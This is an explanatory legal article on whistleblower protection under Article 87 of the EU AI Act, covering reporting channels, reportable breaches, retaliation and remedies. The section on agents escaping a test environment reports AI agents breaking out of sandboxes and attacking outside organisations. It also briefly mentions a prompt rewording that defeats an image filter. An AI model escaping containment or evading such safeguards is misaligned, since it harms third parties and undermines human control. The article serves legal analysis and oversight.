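# The legal basis for whistleblowing to the EU AI Office under Article 87 of the AI Act

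## How does Article 87 connect the AI Office's tool to the Whistleblower Directive?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through another regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. A provider is the company or body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

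The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act for general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems. National authorities enforce most of the rest. Both began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

On 24 November 2025 the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool. The European Commission says the tool is for people professionally connected to the providers that the Office supervises. They can report violations of the AI Act in any EU language, attach documents and withhold their names. Through a secure inbox, the Office can ask anonymous reporters follow-up questions, and reporters can follow the progress of their reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, says contractors and suppliers can use the tool as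 well as employees.

Protection for these people comes from an older law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. It obliges member states to protect people who learn of breaches of certain EU laws through their work and report them. Above all, member states must prohibit retaliation, meaning any unjustified detriment at work that a report prompts, such as dismissal, demotion or harassment.

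The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and companies must obey it even where no national parliament has repeated its rules. The Whistleblower Directive instead requires member states to reach a result through their own legislation, a step called transposition, which was due by 17 December 2021. Article 87 of the AI Act relies on the Directive to protect whistleblowers, so an engineer dismissed for whistleblowing in Dublin or Munich would normally sue under the Irish or German statute that transposes the Directive.

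### The text of Article 87

Article 87 is a single sentence stating that the Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to "the protection of persons reporting such infringements". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments leave the article unchanged. Recital 172 explains why the Directive applies. Recitals are numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation, but they are not binding. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 172 Protection of whistleblowers*, people who act as whistleblowers on infringements of the Act "should be protected under the Union law", and the Directive should therefore apply.

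Article 87's reference to reporting brings in the Directive's rules on channels, which require companies and national authorities to be ready to receive reports and act on them. Its reference to protection brings in the ban on retaliation and the related remedies. If Article 87 covered only protection, whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation, but nobody would have a duty to receive their reports.

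The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on large online platforms, contains nearly the same sentence. Its Article 43, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*, applies the Directive to the reporting of "all breaches" of that law. This provision, too, has two stated purposes, according to Hannes Snellman's *Recital 102*: to give whistleblowers adequate arrangements for alerting the authorities and to protect them from retaliation.

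Article 87 refers to infringements of the Regulation as a whole and does not mention the AI Office, the Commission or any online tool. It is in the AI Act's section on remedies, before the section on the Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models.

### Extending the Directive without amending its Annex

The Directive protects only reports about certain breaches of EU law. An Annex largely defines this material scope by listing laws by name in ten areas, from public procurement to data protection. The Directive also covers two broader categories: breaches affecting the EU's financial interests and breaches relating to the internal market. According to recital 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, references to the listed laws are dynamic, so when legislators amend or replace a listed law, the Directive automatically covers the new version.

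When the EU wants a new law to fall within this scope, it usually adds the law to the Annex. The consolidated text of 30 December 2024, in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), lists the Digital Markets Act among the laws on privacy and network security, and the 2023 regulation on crypto-assets among those on financial services. The AI Act is not among the six amending acts that the text records, although one of them, the directive on corporate sustainability due diligence, has the same date as the AI Act, 13 June 2024.

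A consolidated text can lag behind the law, however. Better Regulation's *Article 36 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2024) reproduces a provision adding the EU's ban on products made with forced labour to the Directive's Annex, and the consolidated text does not yet show this change. The titles of the acts are better evidence, because an EU act's title normally lists the laws it amends. The AI Act's title lists nine, and the Whistleblower Directive is not one of them. Nor is it among the three laws that the Digital Omnibus amended. The Digital Markets Act had amended both the Whistleblower Directive and Directive (EU) 2020/1828, on collective actions for consumers, but the AI Act amended only the latter.

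An employer accused of retaliation could try to use this omission as a defence. Article 5 of the Directive defines breaches by reference to the material scope in Article 2, which points to the Annex. On a literal reading, a law missing from the Annex would be outside that scope unless it fell within one of the two broader categories.

The better view is that Article 87 extends the Directive's scope by itself. The AI Act and the Directive have the same rank, since the Parliament and the Council adopted both, and a later act can extend the scope of an earlier one without amending its text. The employer's reading would also leave Article 87 with almost no effect. Recital 107 of the Directive supports the wider reading. Under that recital, future laws in the relevant policy areas should specify, where appropriate, that the Directive applies, and the legislators should amend the Annex "where necessary".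 Declaring that the Directive applies is therefore a separate step from amending the Annex, which is not always needed.

The Digital Markets Act explains most clearly how the two steps relate. Prighter's *Recital 103* states that the Directive applies "pursuant to this Regulation", meaning because of the Digital Markets Act itself, and that the Annex entry reflects this for legal certainty. It adds that national transposition "is not a condition for the applicability of that Directive" to reports about the Digital Markets Act. Recital 172 of the AI Act contains no such explanation, so the argument for the AI Act is by analogy. The Commission nonetheless takes the same view of the result. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes its statement that from 2 August 2026 reports of AI Act breaches "will fall within the scope of the Whistleblower Directive".

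Leaving the Annex unchanged still has a practical drawback, because an Annex entry gives national legislators a visible change to copy into their own statutes. Ireland made that change for the Digital Markets Act in July 2023, through the Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Digital Markets Act) (Amendment) Regulations 2023* (2023). Where a national statute protects only reports about the laws it lists, a reporter who relies on Article 87 may have to argue that reports about the AI Act are covered, which an updated list would have settled. The Annex also affects which companies need an internal channel. The general threshold is 50 workers, but it does not apply to businesses covered by the financial laws in Part I.B. A crypto-asset firm with ten employees must therefore have a channel, while an AI developer of the same size generally need not, unless another listed law or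 a stricter national rule applies.

### The reporting routes and the role of Article 6(4)

Once the Directive applies, a person who discovers a breach of the AI Act at work has four ways to report it with protection.

Internal reporting, under Articles 7 to 9, goes to the company itself. The company must acknowledge the report within seven days, assign it to an impartial person or department, and give feedback within three months. Member states must encourage people to try this route first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. Article 10 still allows a person to go straight to an outside authority, and recital 62 gives examples of when that makes sense, such as when the person ultimately in charge is involved in the breach or someone might destroy the evidence.

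Articles 10 to 12 govern reports to national authorities. Each member state must designate authorities to receive reports and ensure that they run independent, confidential channels. These authorities must acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Where EU or national law provides for it, they pass the information on to the EU body concerned.

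Article 6(4) covers reports made directly to EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, the route the whistleblower tool uses. Article 15 protects a person who goes public after an external report has produced no appropriate action in time. It otherwise protects them only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

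Without Article 6(4), a report through the AI Office's tool would not count as internal reporting, external reporting or public disclosure, one of which Article 6(1) requires for protection. External reporting means reporting to a "competent authority", which Article 5(14) defines as a *national* authority. The AI Office is not one, because Article 3(47) of the AI Act treats references to it as references to the Commission, an EU institution. The Directive's definition of retaliation would also be a problem, since it covers only measures prompted by one of the same three acts.

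Article 6(4) of the Directive closes this gap. People who report to "relevant" EU institutions qualify for protection "under the same conditions as persons who report externally", provided that the breach falls within the Directive's scope. The AI Office is most clearly relevant for reports about general-purpose AI models, because Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on them. Article 87 brings breaches of the AI Act within the Directive's scope. The legal link between the tool and the Directive thus needs both Article 87, to cover the subject of the report, and Article 6(4), to cover its recipient.

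Article 6(4) protects people who report to the AI Office under the same conditions as those who report to national authorities, but it does not extend to the Commission the deadlines and design rules that Articles 11 and 12 impose on member states and their authorities. The AI Office has committed itself to similar deadlines, though the Directive does not require it to. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists an acknowledgement within seven working days and feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for AI whistleblowers written before the tool opened, expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which could then refer cases to European bodies. This is hard to support for the right to protection, which is the same on both routes under Article 6(4). It is more convincing as a point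 about procedure, because national authorities have statutory duties towards the reporter that the Directive does not impose on the Commission.

The difference could also matter to someone who later wants to go public. Article 15 requires that they first reported under the chapters on internal and national channels, and that the deadline for action was missed. It is uncertain whether an unanswered report to the AI Office would count. The phrase "under the same conditions" supports an argument that it would, but a cautious reporter would not rely on that alone.

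### No duty to run a channel

Article 87 does not oblige the Commission to operate the whistleblower tool. The AI Office opened it more than eight months before the protection for AI Act reports took effect. Koivula and Koch trace the idea of a dedicated channel to a recommendation by the chairs and vice-chairs of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission already ran comparable tools in other fields. Recital 17 of the Directive refers to one for competition law, and the European Commission's *Whistleblower tool* for the Digital Markets Act also accepts anonymous reports. Recital 69 leaves such EU channels unchanged but extends the common minimum standards of protection to the people who use them.

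Article 87 of the AI Act provides for the Directive's protection but does not require the AI Office to have a reporting channel. EU legislators did impose that duty on another body. In June 2024, the month in which they adopted the AI Act, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2024/1620, which created a European authority against money laundering. Under its Article 90, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 90 Reporting of breaches and protection of reporting persons* (2024), the authority "shall have in place dedicated reporting channels", and the people who use them have the Directive's protection where it applies. Because Article 87 contains no such requirement, the Commission could close or redesign its tool without infringing it. Protection under Article 6(4) of the Directive does not depend on using the tool, so an engineer who sent the AI Office a letter could also qualify.

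### The AI Office's complaint channels

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels, which rest on other articles of the AI Act and serve other people.

| Channel | Provision of the AI Act | Who may use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | None requires it; Article 87 supplies the protection | People professionally connected to the companies concerned | Violations within the AI Office's remit | Yes |
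| AI Act Complaint Tool | Article 85 | Any person or organisation | AI systems under the Office's exclusive competence | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Article 89(2) | Providers of AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model | Duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55 | No |

According to the European Commission, the Complaint Tool does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, the rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out a separate channel for those complaints, open only to downstream providers. The whistleblower tool is therefore the only one of the three channels through which an individual insider can report a model provider's breach of these rules. Both complaint pages describe the whistleblower tool as open to people connected to "providers or deployers"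 (deployers are organisations that use AI systems in their work), but the Commission's page on the tool mentions only providers.

Complainants must give their names and contact details, and in the downstream channel these details can reach the company they complain about. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, reports that under that channel's privacy statement, the parties concerned can access the file when they exercise their rights of defence, and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file.

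Filing a complaint under Article 85 does not by itself give someone whistleblower protection under the Directive. Any natural or legal person with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain, but a "reporting person" under the Directive must be a natural person who learned of the breach through work. An employee who uses the complaint form could probably still claim protection, because she has reported to an EU institution and Article 6(4) does not require a particular form, though she would have given up her anonymity.

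## Which breaches of the AI Act can be reported with protection?

Under Article 5(1) of the Whistleblower Directive, an act or omission is a breach if it is unlawful under a law within the Directive's scope, which through Article 87 includes the AI Act. It is also a breach if it respects the wording of that law but defeats its object or purpose. Koivula and Koch say this covers the "spirit of the law". For example, the AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except those intended for medical or safety reasons. A company that sold such a system to measure enthusiasm but labelled it a safety product would at least defeat the purpose of the ban.

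The reporter does not need proof, and the breach need not have happened yet. Under Article 5(2) of the Whistleblower Directive, reportable information includes "reasonable suspicions" about actual or potential breaches that have occurred or "are very likely to occur". It also includes attempts to conceal a breach, such as deleting test results before a regulator can ask for them. The breach can be at the reporter's current or former employer, or at another organisation they deal with through work. For example, a security tester at an outside firm can report an AI developer that is the firm's client. The developer can be based outside the EU, because the AI Act binds anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market.

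### The duties and their dates

A company can breach only a duty that already binds it, and the AI Act's duties start on different dates.

| Duty | Example of a reportable breach | Binding from |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices (Article 5) | An employer uses AI to rate workers' moods from webcam video | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on generating non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material (Article 5, added in 2026) | A company sells an app that undresses people in photographs without their consent | 27 July 2026 at the earliest |
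| All general-purpose AI models (Articles 53 and 54) | A provider has no policy for complying with copyright law | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models with systemic risk (Article 55) | A provider leaves its most advanced model poorly protected against theft | Same dates |
| Transparency (Article 50) | A customer-service chatbot passes itself off as a human | 2 August 2026, with a short transition for marking AI-generated content |
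| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | An employer screens job applicants with a system that no human oversees | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | A manufacturer sells a lift whose AI safety component has had no risk assessment | 2 August 2028 |

WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, sets out the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, transparency and high-risk systems. Breaches of smaller duties can also be reported with protection. Article 4, for instance, requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, so an employer that takes none is in breach.

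Under the two bans added in 2026, selling an image generator is unlawful if its purpose is to produce the banned material. It is also unlawful if the provider has no adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. An engineer who knows that simply rewording a prompt defeats the filter, and that managers have declined to fix it, would have a strong report. Users of the system breach the bans only if they set out to produce the material. A report about conduct before 27 July 2026, when the Omnibus entered into force, cannot rely on either ban.

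A general-purpose model's release date determines when its provider must comply with Article 53. A provider that released a model in March 2025 without a copyright policy does not breach the article until August 2027, but if it released a successor without one that October, it was in breach immediately. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch use poor cybersecurity at such a provider as their example of a reportable breach.

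Providers of generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Missing marks on content from these generators are now a breach, but an employee who reported them in October would have been describing lawful conduct.

### Reports made before a duty applies

The postponement of the high-risk rules limits what whistleblowers can report for now. Suppose that in December 2026 an employee of a recruitment company finds that its software rejects most applicants over fifty and that nobody reviews the rejections. The AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight will not bind the company for another year, so the employee cannot yet report a breach of them.

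She could report a potential breach only if it is very likely to occur. This would be hard to show in 2026, because the company would still have a year to correct the software. It would be much easier to show in November 2027 if managers had decided to launch a new version in January 2028 without human oversight.

Her better option in 2026 is to rely on another law. Koivula and Koch point out that the Directive covered data protection, consumer protection, product safety and network security before the AI Act existed. The recruitment software processes personal data, so she could report a suspected breach of data protection law and describe the AI system as the cause. Some AI Act duties may also apply already. For example, if the software inferred applicants' race from their photographs, it could fall under the ban on certain kinds of biometric categorisation.

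### The AI Office's remit and the tool's invitation

Article 87 covers infringements of the whole Act, including those that only a national authority can punish. The AI Office can enforce only part of the Act. It alone supervises general-purpose AI models, and the amended Article 75(1) also gives it exclusive responsibility for some AI systems. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, these are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. If an unrelated start-up builds a chatbot on the same model, a national authority normally supervises the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model.

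There are exceptions even where one company makes both the model and the system. CADE lists products covered by the legislation in Annex I, certain high-risk systems in Annex III, and systems for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems that EU institutions use.

Within its remit, the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. CADE reports that the Omnibus added on-site inspections and periodic penalty payments. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, so a report may lead to a conversation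 with the company before any formal step.

These powers also give whistleblowers more to report. A company can be fined for "giving misleading answers" to the Commission or blocking an evaluation, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web. An employee who knows that her company's reply omitted failed safety tests could report the reply, even if she is unsure whether the failures broke any rule.

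The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports in looser terms. It asks for "harmful practices or other violations", which treats harmful practices as violations of the Act. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reads the invitation more broadly. Its *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* lists "harmful practices" as an alternative to suspected infringements, provided that they might endanger people's rights, health or safety, or damage public trust. Many harmful practices are legal, however. A developer might halve the time for safety testing to beat a competitor and still meet every requirement. The AI Office may want to know this, but its invitation cannot extend the Directive's scope. An employee who reported the shorter testing would be protected only if she reasonably believed that she was reporting a breach.

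### Reports outside the Office's remit

An insider may easily send the AI Office a report that belongs with a national authority. For ordinary complaints, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* states that the Office will tell complainants if their case is outside its remit and, with their consent, may refer it to the right authority. The Commission makes no such promise on its page about the whistleblower tool. Article 11(6) of the Directive requires authorities that lack competence over a report to pass it on securely and inform the reporter, but it binds national authorities, not the Commission.

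A misdirected report could also weaken the reporter's protection. Article 6(4) protects people who report to "relevant" EU institutions, and an employer could argue that the AI Office is not relevant to a breach of rules it cannot enforce. The reporter could answer that the Office is part of the Commission, which monitors the application of all EU law, and that Article 6(4) does not require a power to punish. This is persuasive, but it is safer to send a doubtful case to a national authority, which must forward it if necessary.

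### Research, internal use and military systems

Article 2 excludes some activities from the AI Act, so a company cannot breach the Act through them. Two of these exclusions concern research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university model built only to study protein folding would normally qualify. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. A commercial chatbot still in development would be exempt on this basis until its release. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and other EU laws continue to apply.

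Internal use is harder to classify. AI companies often use a new model internally before they sell it, and they may never release some models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and calls the Act's application to such use an open question. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

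Protection for a report about internal use may depend on whether it concerns an AI system or the model within it. A company puts a *system* into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union", so an internal recruitment system in a Paris office can fall under the Act. The definition does not clearly cover a system used only in San Francisco, although the Act can also apply where people use the system's output in the EU. The duties for general-purpose *models* depend on the model being placed on the market, and the definition of that term does not mention own use. Under Recital 97, these duties should also not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An employee worried about an unreleased model that writes her company's code therefore has a weaker case than one worried about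 a model already on sale. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether risks arising only from internal deployment qualify.

The Commission told Soares, as reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties for the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until retirement. This view is easiest to reconcile with Article 2(8) if the provider eventually sells the model, because the Office can then ask how the provider handled risks during development. If the provider never sells it, the view is difficult to reconcile with the text.

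The Act also excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer who reports a flaw in targeting software built only for an army is therefore not reporting a breach of the AI Act. The exclusion refers to systems, not models, so a general-purpose model on public sale remains regulated even if a defence ministry also uses it. The Directive also leaves the rules on classified information intact and generally does not cover reports about defence procurement.

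### Broken commitments under the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission endorsed it as a way to comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers have signed it, but Meta has not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers can also meet their duties by other means.

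Breaking a commitment in the Code is therefore not automatically an infringement, but it can be good evidence of one. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents. If a signatory skipped that reassessment and did nothing equivalent, it might be breaching its duty under Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks. A careful reporter would explain that connection and say whether the company took any alternative measure. The same applies to a company's own published safety policy, which is not EU law either.

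### An employee reports that AI agents escaped a test environment

An employee might learn that her company's AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as running code, have escaped a test environment and broken into another organisation's computers, as happened several times in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September.

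On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By mid-October the Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, Stanciuc writes.

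Lawyers disagree about whether the escape was an infringement. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the main arguments from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and thought it a stretch to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

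For a model that the company has never released, Scannell's reading fits the text better. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on the effects of a test. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. That exception would fit better if the company had deliberately run the agents on the live internet.

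If the agents ran on a model already on sale in the EU, the exemption is much weaker, and Article 55 applies if the model poses systemic risk. Even then, to prove an infringement, the Office would need to show more than the escape itself, such as a missing risk assessment, poor security or a failure to report a serious incident. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required about an escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a software repository. Under the Act, an escape is a serious incident only if it involves serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

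**Could the employee reasonably believe that it was an infringement?** She has a much stronger case on this question. Protection depends on whether she had reasonable grounds for her belief when she reported, not on how a court later interprets Article 2(8). If agents had broken into an outside company with customers in the EU, she could point out that the Commission considers the Act enforceable in such a case. An employer would struggle to show that she was unreasonable to share the regulator's view. Her position would be weaker if an unreleased model had escaped from one internal test environment into another and affected nobody outside the company.

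Her report will be more useful, and her belief easier to defend, if she states whether the model was on the EU market, which outside systems the agents reached, what risk assessment preceded the test and whether the company informed the AI Office. If the agents obtained personal data, she can also report a suspected breach of data protection law, whether or not the AI Act's research exemption applies.

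## What protection does a person who reports receive?

Protection under the Whistleblower Directive requires a work-related connection to the company but not an employment contract. Article 4 covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees. It also covers people who work under a contractor or supplier, such as a data labeller at an outsourcing firm. Former staff can report what they learned in the job, and job applicants can report what they learned during recruitment.

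The Commission's FAQ, quoted by Creatives Unite, describes the tool's users more narrowly than Article 4 does. It lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members, but not applicants, trainees or volunteers. Those three groups can still claim protection, because Article 4 sets the minimum that national law must cover.

Some people qualify for protection without reporting anything. A facilitator confidentially helps the reporter in a work-related context, such as a colleague who helps her assemble documents. Koivula and Koch point out that only individuals can be facilitators, so support organisations do not qualify. Other colleagues and relatives qualify if they could suffer retaliation at work, for example a brother at the same company. Businesses connected with the reporter through work also qualify, so a client may not punish a security tester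 by cancelling its contract with her firm.

### Reasonable grounds

Under Article 6(1), people who report qualify for protection only if they had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that their information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. Suppose an engineer concludes from a log that outsiders have downloaded her company's model, but the log turns out to record an authorised backup. She keeps her protection if her reading was reasonable at the time. Her case would be much weaker if she had passed on a rumour that she could easily have checked.

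Article 6 sets no condition about motive, so an engineer angry about a missed promotion qualifies for protection on the same terms as one who worries only about safety. But Article 23(2) requires member states to punish people who knowingly make false reports and to provide for compensation for the damage those reports cause.

Article 6(3) protects people who report anonymously if someone later identifies them and they suffer retaliation. Member states can decide whether their own authorities must accept anonymous reports, and Koivula and Koch note that not all do. Unlike some national channels, the AI Office's tool accepts anonymous reports.

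### The ban on retaliation

Article 19 prohibits every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, suspension and demotion, and measures an employer could more easily present as routine, such as a poor performance review, a transfer or the non-renewal of a temporary contract. It also lists ostracism, damage to someone's reputation on social media, psychiatric referrals and blacklisting, where companies in an industry agree, formally or informally, not to hire someone. Blacklisting could be especially damaging in AI because few companies develop the most advanced models.

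Article 19's list of prohibited forms of retaliation is not exhaustive, and some of its entries are broad, such as financial loss. Staff at AI start-ups often receive part of their pay in shares, so withholding an employee's shares because they reported the company would fall under this entry.

An employer can still dismiss a whistleblower for a reason unrelated to the report, such as theft.

### Non-disclosure agreements and trade secrets

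A non-disclosure agreement does not make a protected report unlawful. Under Article 21(2), people who report in accordance with the Directive do not breach any restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. For example, an engineer reporting weak security may need to send an audit showing who can access a model, but would hardly need to send the model itself.

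If a company sues a whistleblower for defamation, breach of copyright or disclosure of trade secrets, she can rely on her report to seek dismissal of the case under Article 21(7) of the Directive. That article treats the disclosure of a trade secret as lawful if she meets the Directive's conditions. Koivula and Koch say the disclosure must also serve the public interest, but Article 21(7) contains no separate test for this.

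Under Article 21(3), a whistleblower is also not liable for acquiring or accessing the information, unless doing so was a separate criminal offence. An engineer who copies a document she may read but not take home would normally have this immunity. If she hacks into her manager's account, national criminal law applies. Koivula and Koch recommend that whistleblowers who need to preserve evidence photograph the screen with a personal device, because an employer might detect a screenshot taken on a work computer. They also warn against removing or deleting files inappropriately.

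The immunity does not override legal or medical privilege. An employee who forwards advice from the company's lawyer on whether a model breaches the AI Act may therefore be liable, even if the advice is her best evidence.

Employers cannot avoid these rules by contract. Article 24 invalidates any agreement, policy or condition of employment that waives or limits the Directive's rights, including a clause that sends future disputes to private arbitration. AI companies' contracts have already raised this concern in the United States, where Senator Charles Grassley wrote to OpenAI in 2024 that non-disclosure agreements might hinder whistleblowers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*.

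### Remedies, support and penalties

Member states must provide full compensation for the damage that retaliation causes. They must also offer interim relief while a case is pending, such as an order suspending a dismissal. National law determines the details. Koivula and Koch list reinstatement and full back pay among the remedies, and say that some countries add further damages.

Article 20 of the Whistleblower Directive requires free, independent advice for whistleblowers, and legal aid in criminal and cross-border civil proceedings under existing EU rules. Member states may also offer financial and psychological support, as Belgium does through its Federal Institute for Human Rights.

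Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Their findings suggest that programmes work better if they protect whistleblowers, accept anonymous reports and pay rewards, though thirty cases are too few to show how much difference rewards make. The EU provides protection and accepts anonymous reports, but neither the Directive nor the AI Office offers a reward.

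Article 23 also requires member states to penalise anyone who obstructs a report, retaliates against a whistleblower, brings vexatious proceedings against them or breaches the duty to keep their identity confidential.

Whistleblowers must seek these remedies from national courts and authorities. Neither the Directive nor the AI Act gives the AI Office the "powers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation" that Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* attributes to it. The Office cannot reinstate an engineer who was dismissed for reporting poor cybersecurity, though it can fine the company for the cybersecurity failings.

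### An engineer reports weak cybersecurity and loses her job

Suppose Marta is a security engineer in Munich at a company that released a general-purpose model with systemic risk in 2026. She discovers that hundreds of contractors share a password that lets them download the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Her managers refuse to change this, which could breach the company's cybersecurity duty under Article 55 of the AI Act. In September Marta reports the problem through the AI Office's tool, giving her name. In February the company dismisses her, citing poor performance.

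If she sues, Article 21(5) of the Directive divides the burden of proof as follows:

1. Marta proves that she made the report. A copy of it and the Office's acknowledgement should be enough.
2. She proves that she suffered a detriment, for which she can use the dismissal letter.
3. The court presumes that the company dismissed her in retaliation for the report. She does not need an email or a witness to prove the connection.
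4. The company must prove that it had duly justified grounds for dismissing her. If it fails, the presumption stands.

The presumption covers only the reason for the dismissal. The company can still argue that Marta never qualified for protection, so she should be ready to show her reasonable grounds, such as the access settings and her managers' replies. She does not have to prove that the company breached Article 55, so she can still win her case even if the Office later finds that other safeguards made the model secure enough.

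The company could rebut the presumption by producing written warnings from before September, or by showing that it dismissed other engineers for similar failings. A bad review from November would help it less, because the review could be retaliation. The presumption still applies even though five months passed between the report and the dismissal, since Article 21(5) sets no time limit, but a much longer gap would make the company's explanation more believable.

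Mixed motives are harder to judge. The company might have needed to cut ten jobs but included Marta's because she had reported it. Article 21(5) requires only "duly justified grounds", and the company could argue that the need for cuts was enough. Koivula and Koch say the employer must show that its action was unrelated to the report, in which case Marta would win. Recital 93 of the Directive supports their reading.

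If Marta had reported anonymously, she would first have to prove that she wrote the report. The company could also say it did not know who made the report. Article 21(5) does not require her to prove that the company knew, but a report can hardly have prompted the dismissal if the managers were unaware of it. She should therefore keep a copy of the report, the acknowledgement and her login details for the secure inbox. She could ask the Office to confirm that the report came from that inbox, though the Directive does not oblige it to.

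Colleagues and relatives may find it harder to prove retaliation, because Article 21(5) gives the presumption to "the reporting person". If the company dismissed Marta's brother instead, he might have to prove that it did so because of her report. He could argue that Article 4(4) extends the presumption to him, because it applies the Directive's protective measures to relatives "where relevant".

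### Confidentiality in law and in the AI Office's promises

Under Article 16 of the Directive, only authorised staff may know a reporter's identity, or details from which others could work it out, unless she explicitly consents to disclosure. EU or national law can also require disclosure in a national investigation or court proceedings, for example to safeguard the accused company's rights of defence, but the disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The authority must warn the reporter beforehand and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would endanger the investigation or proceedings.

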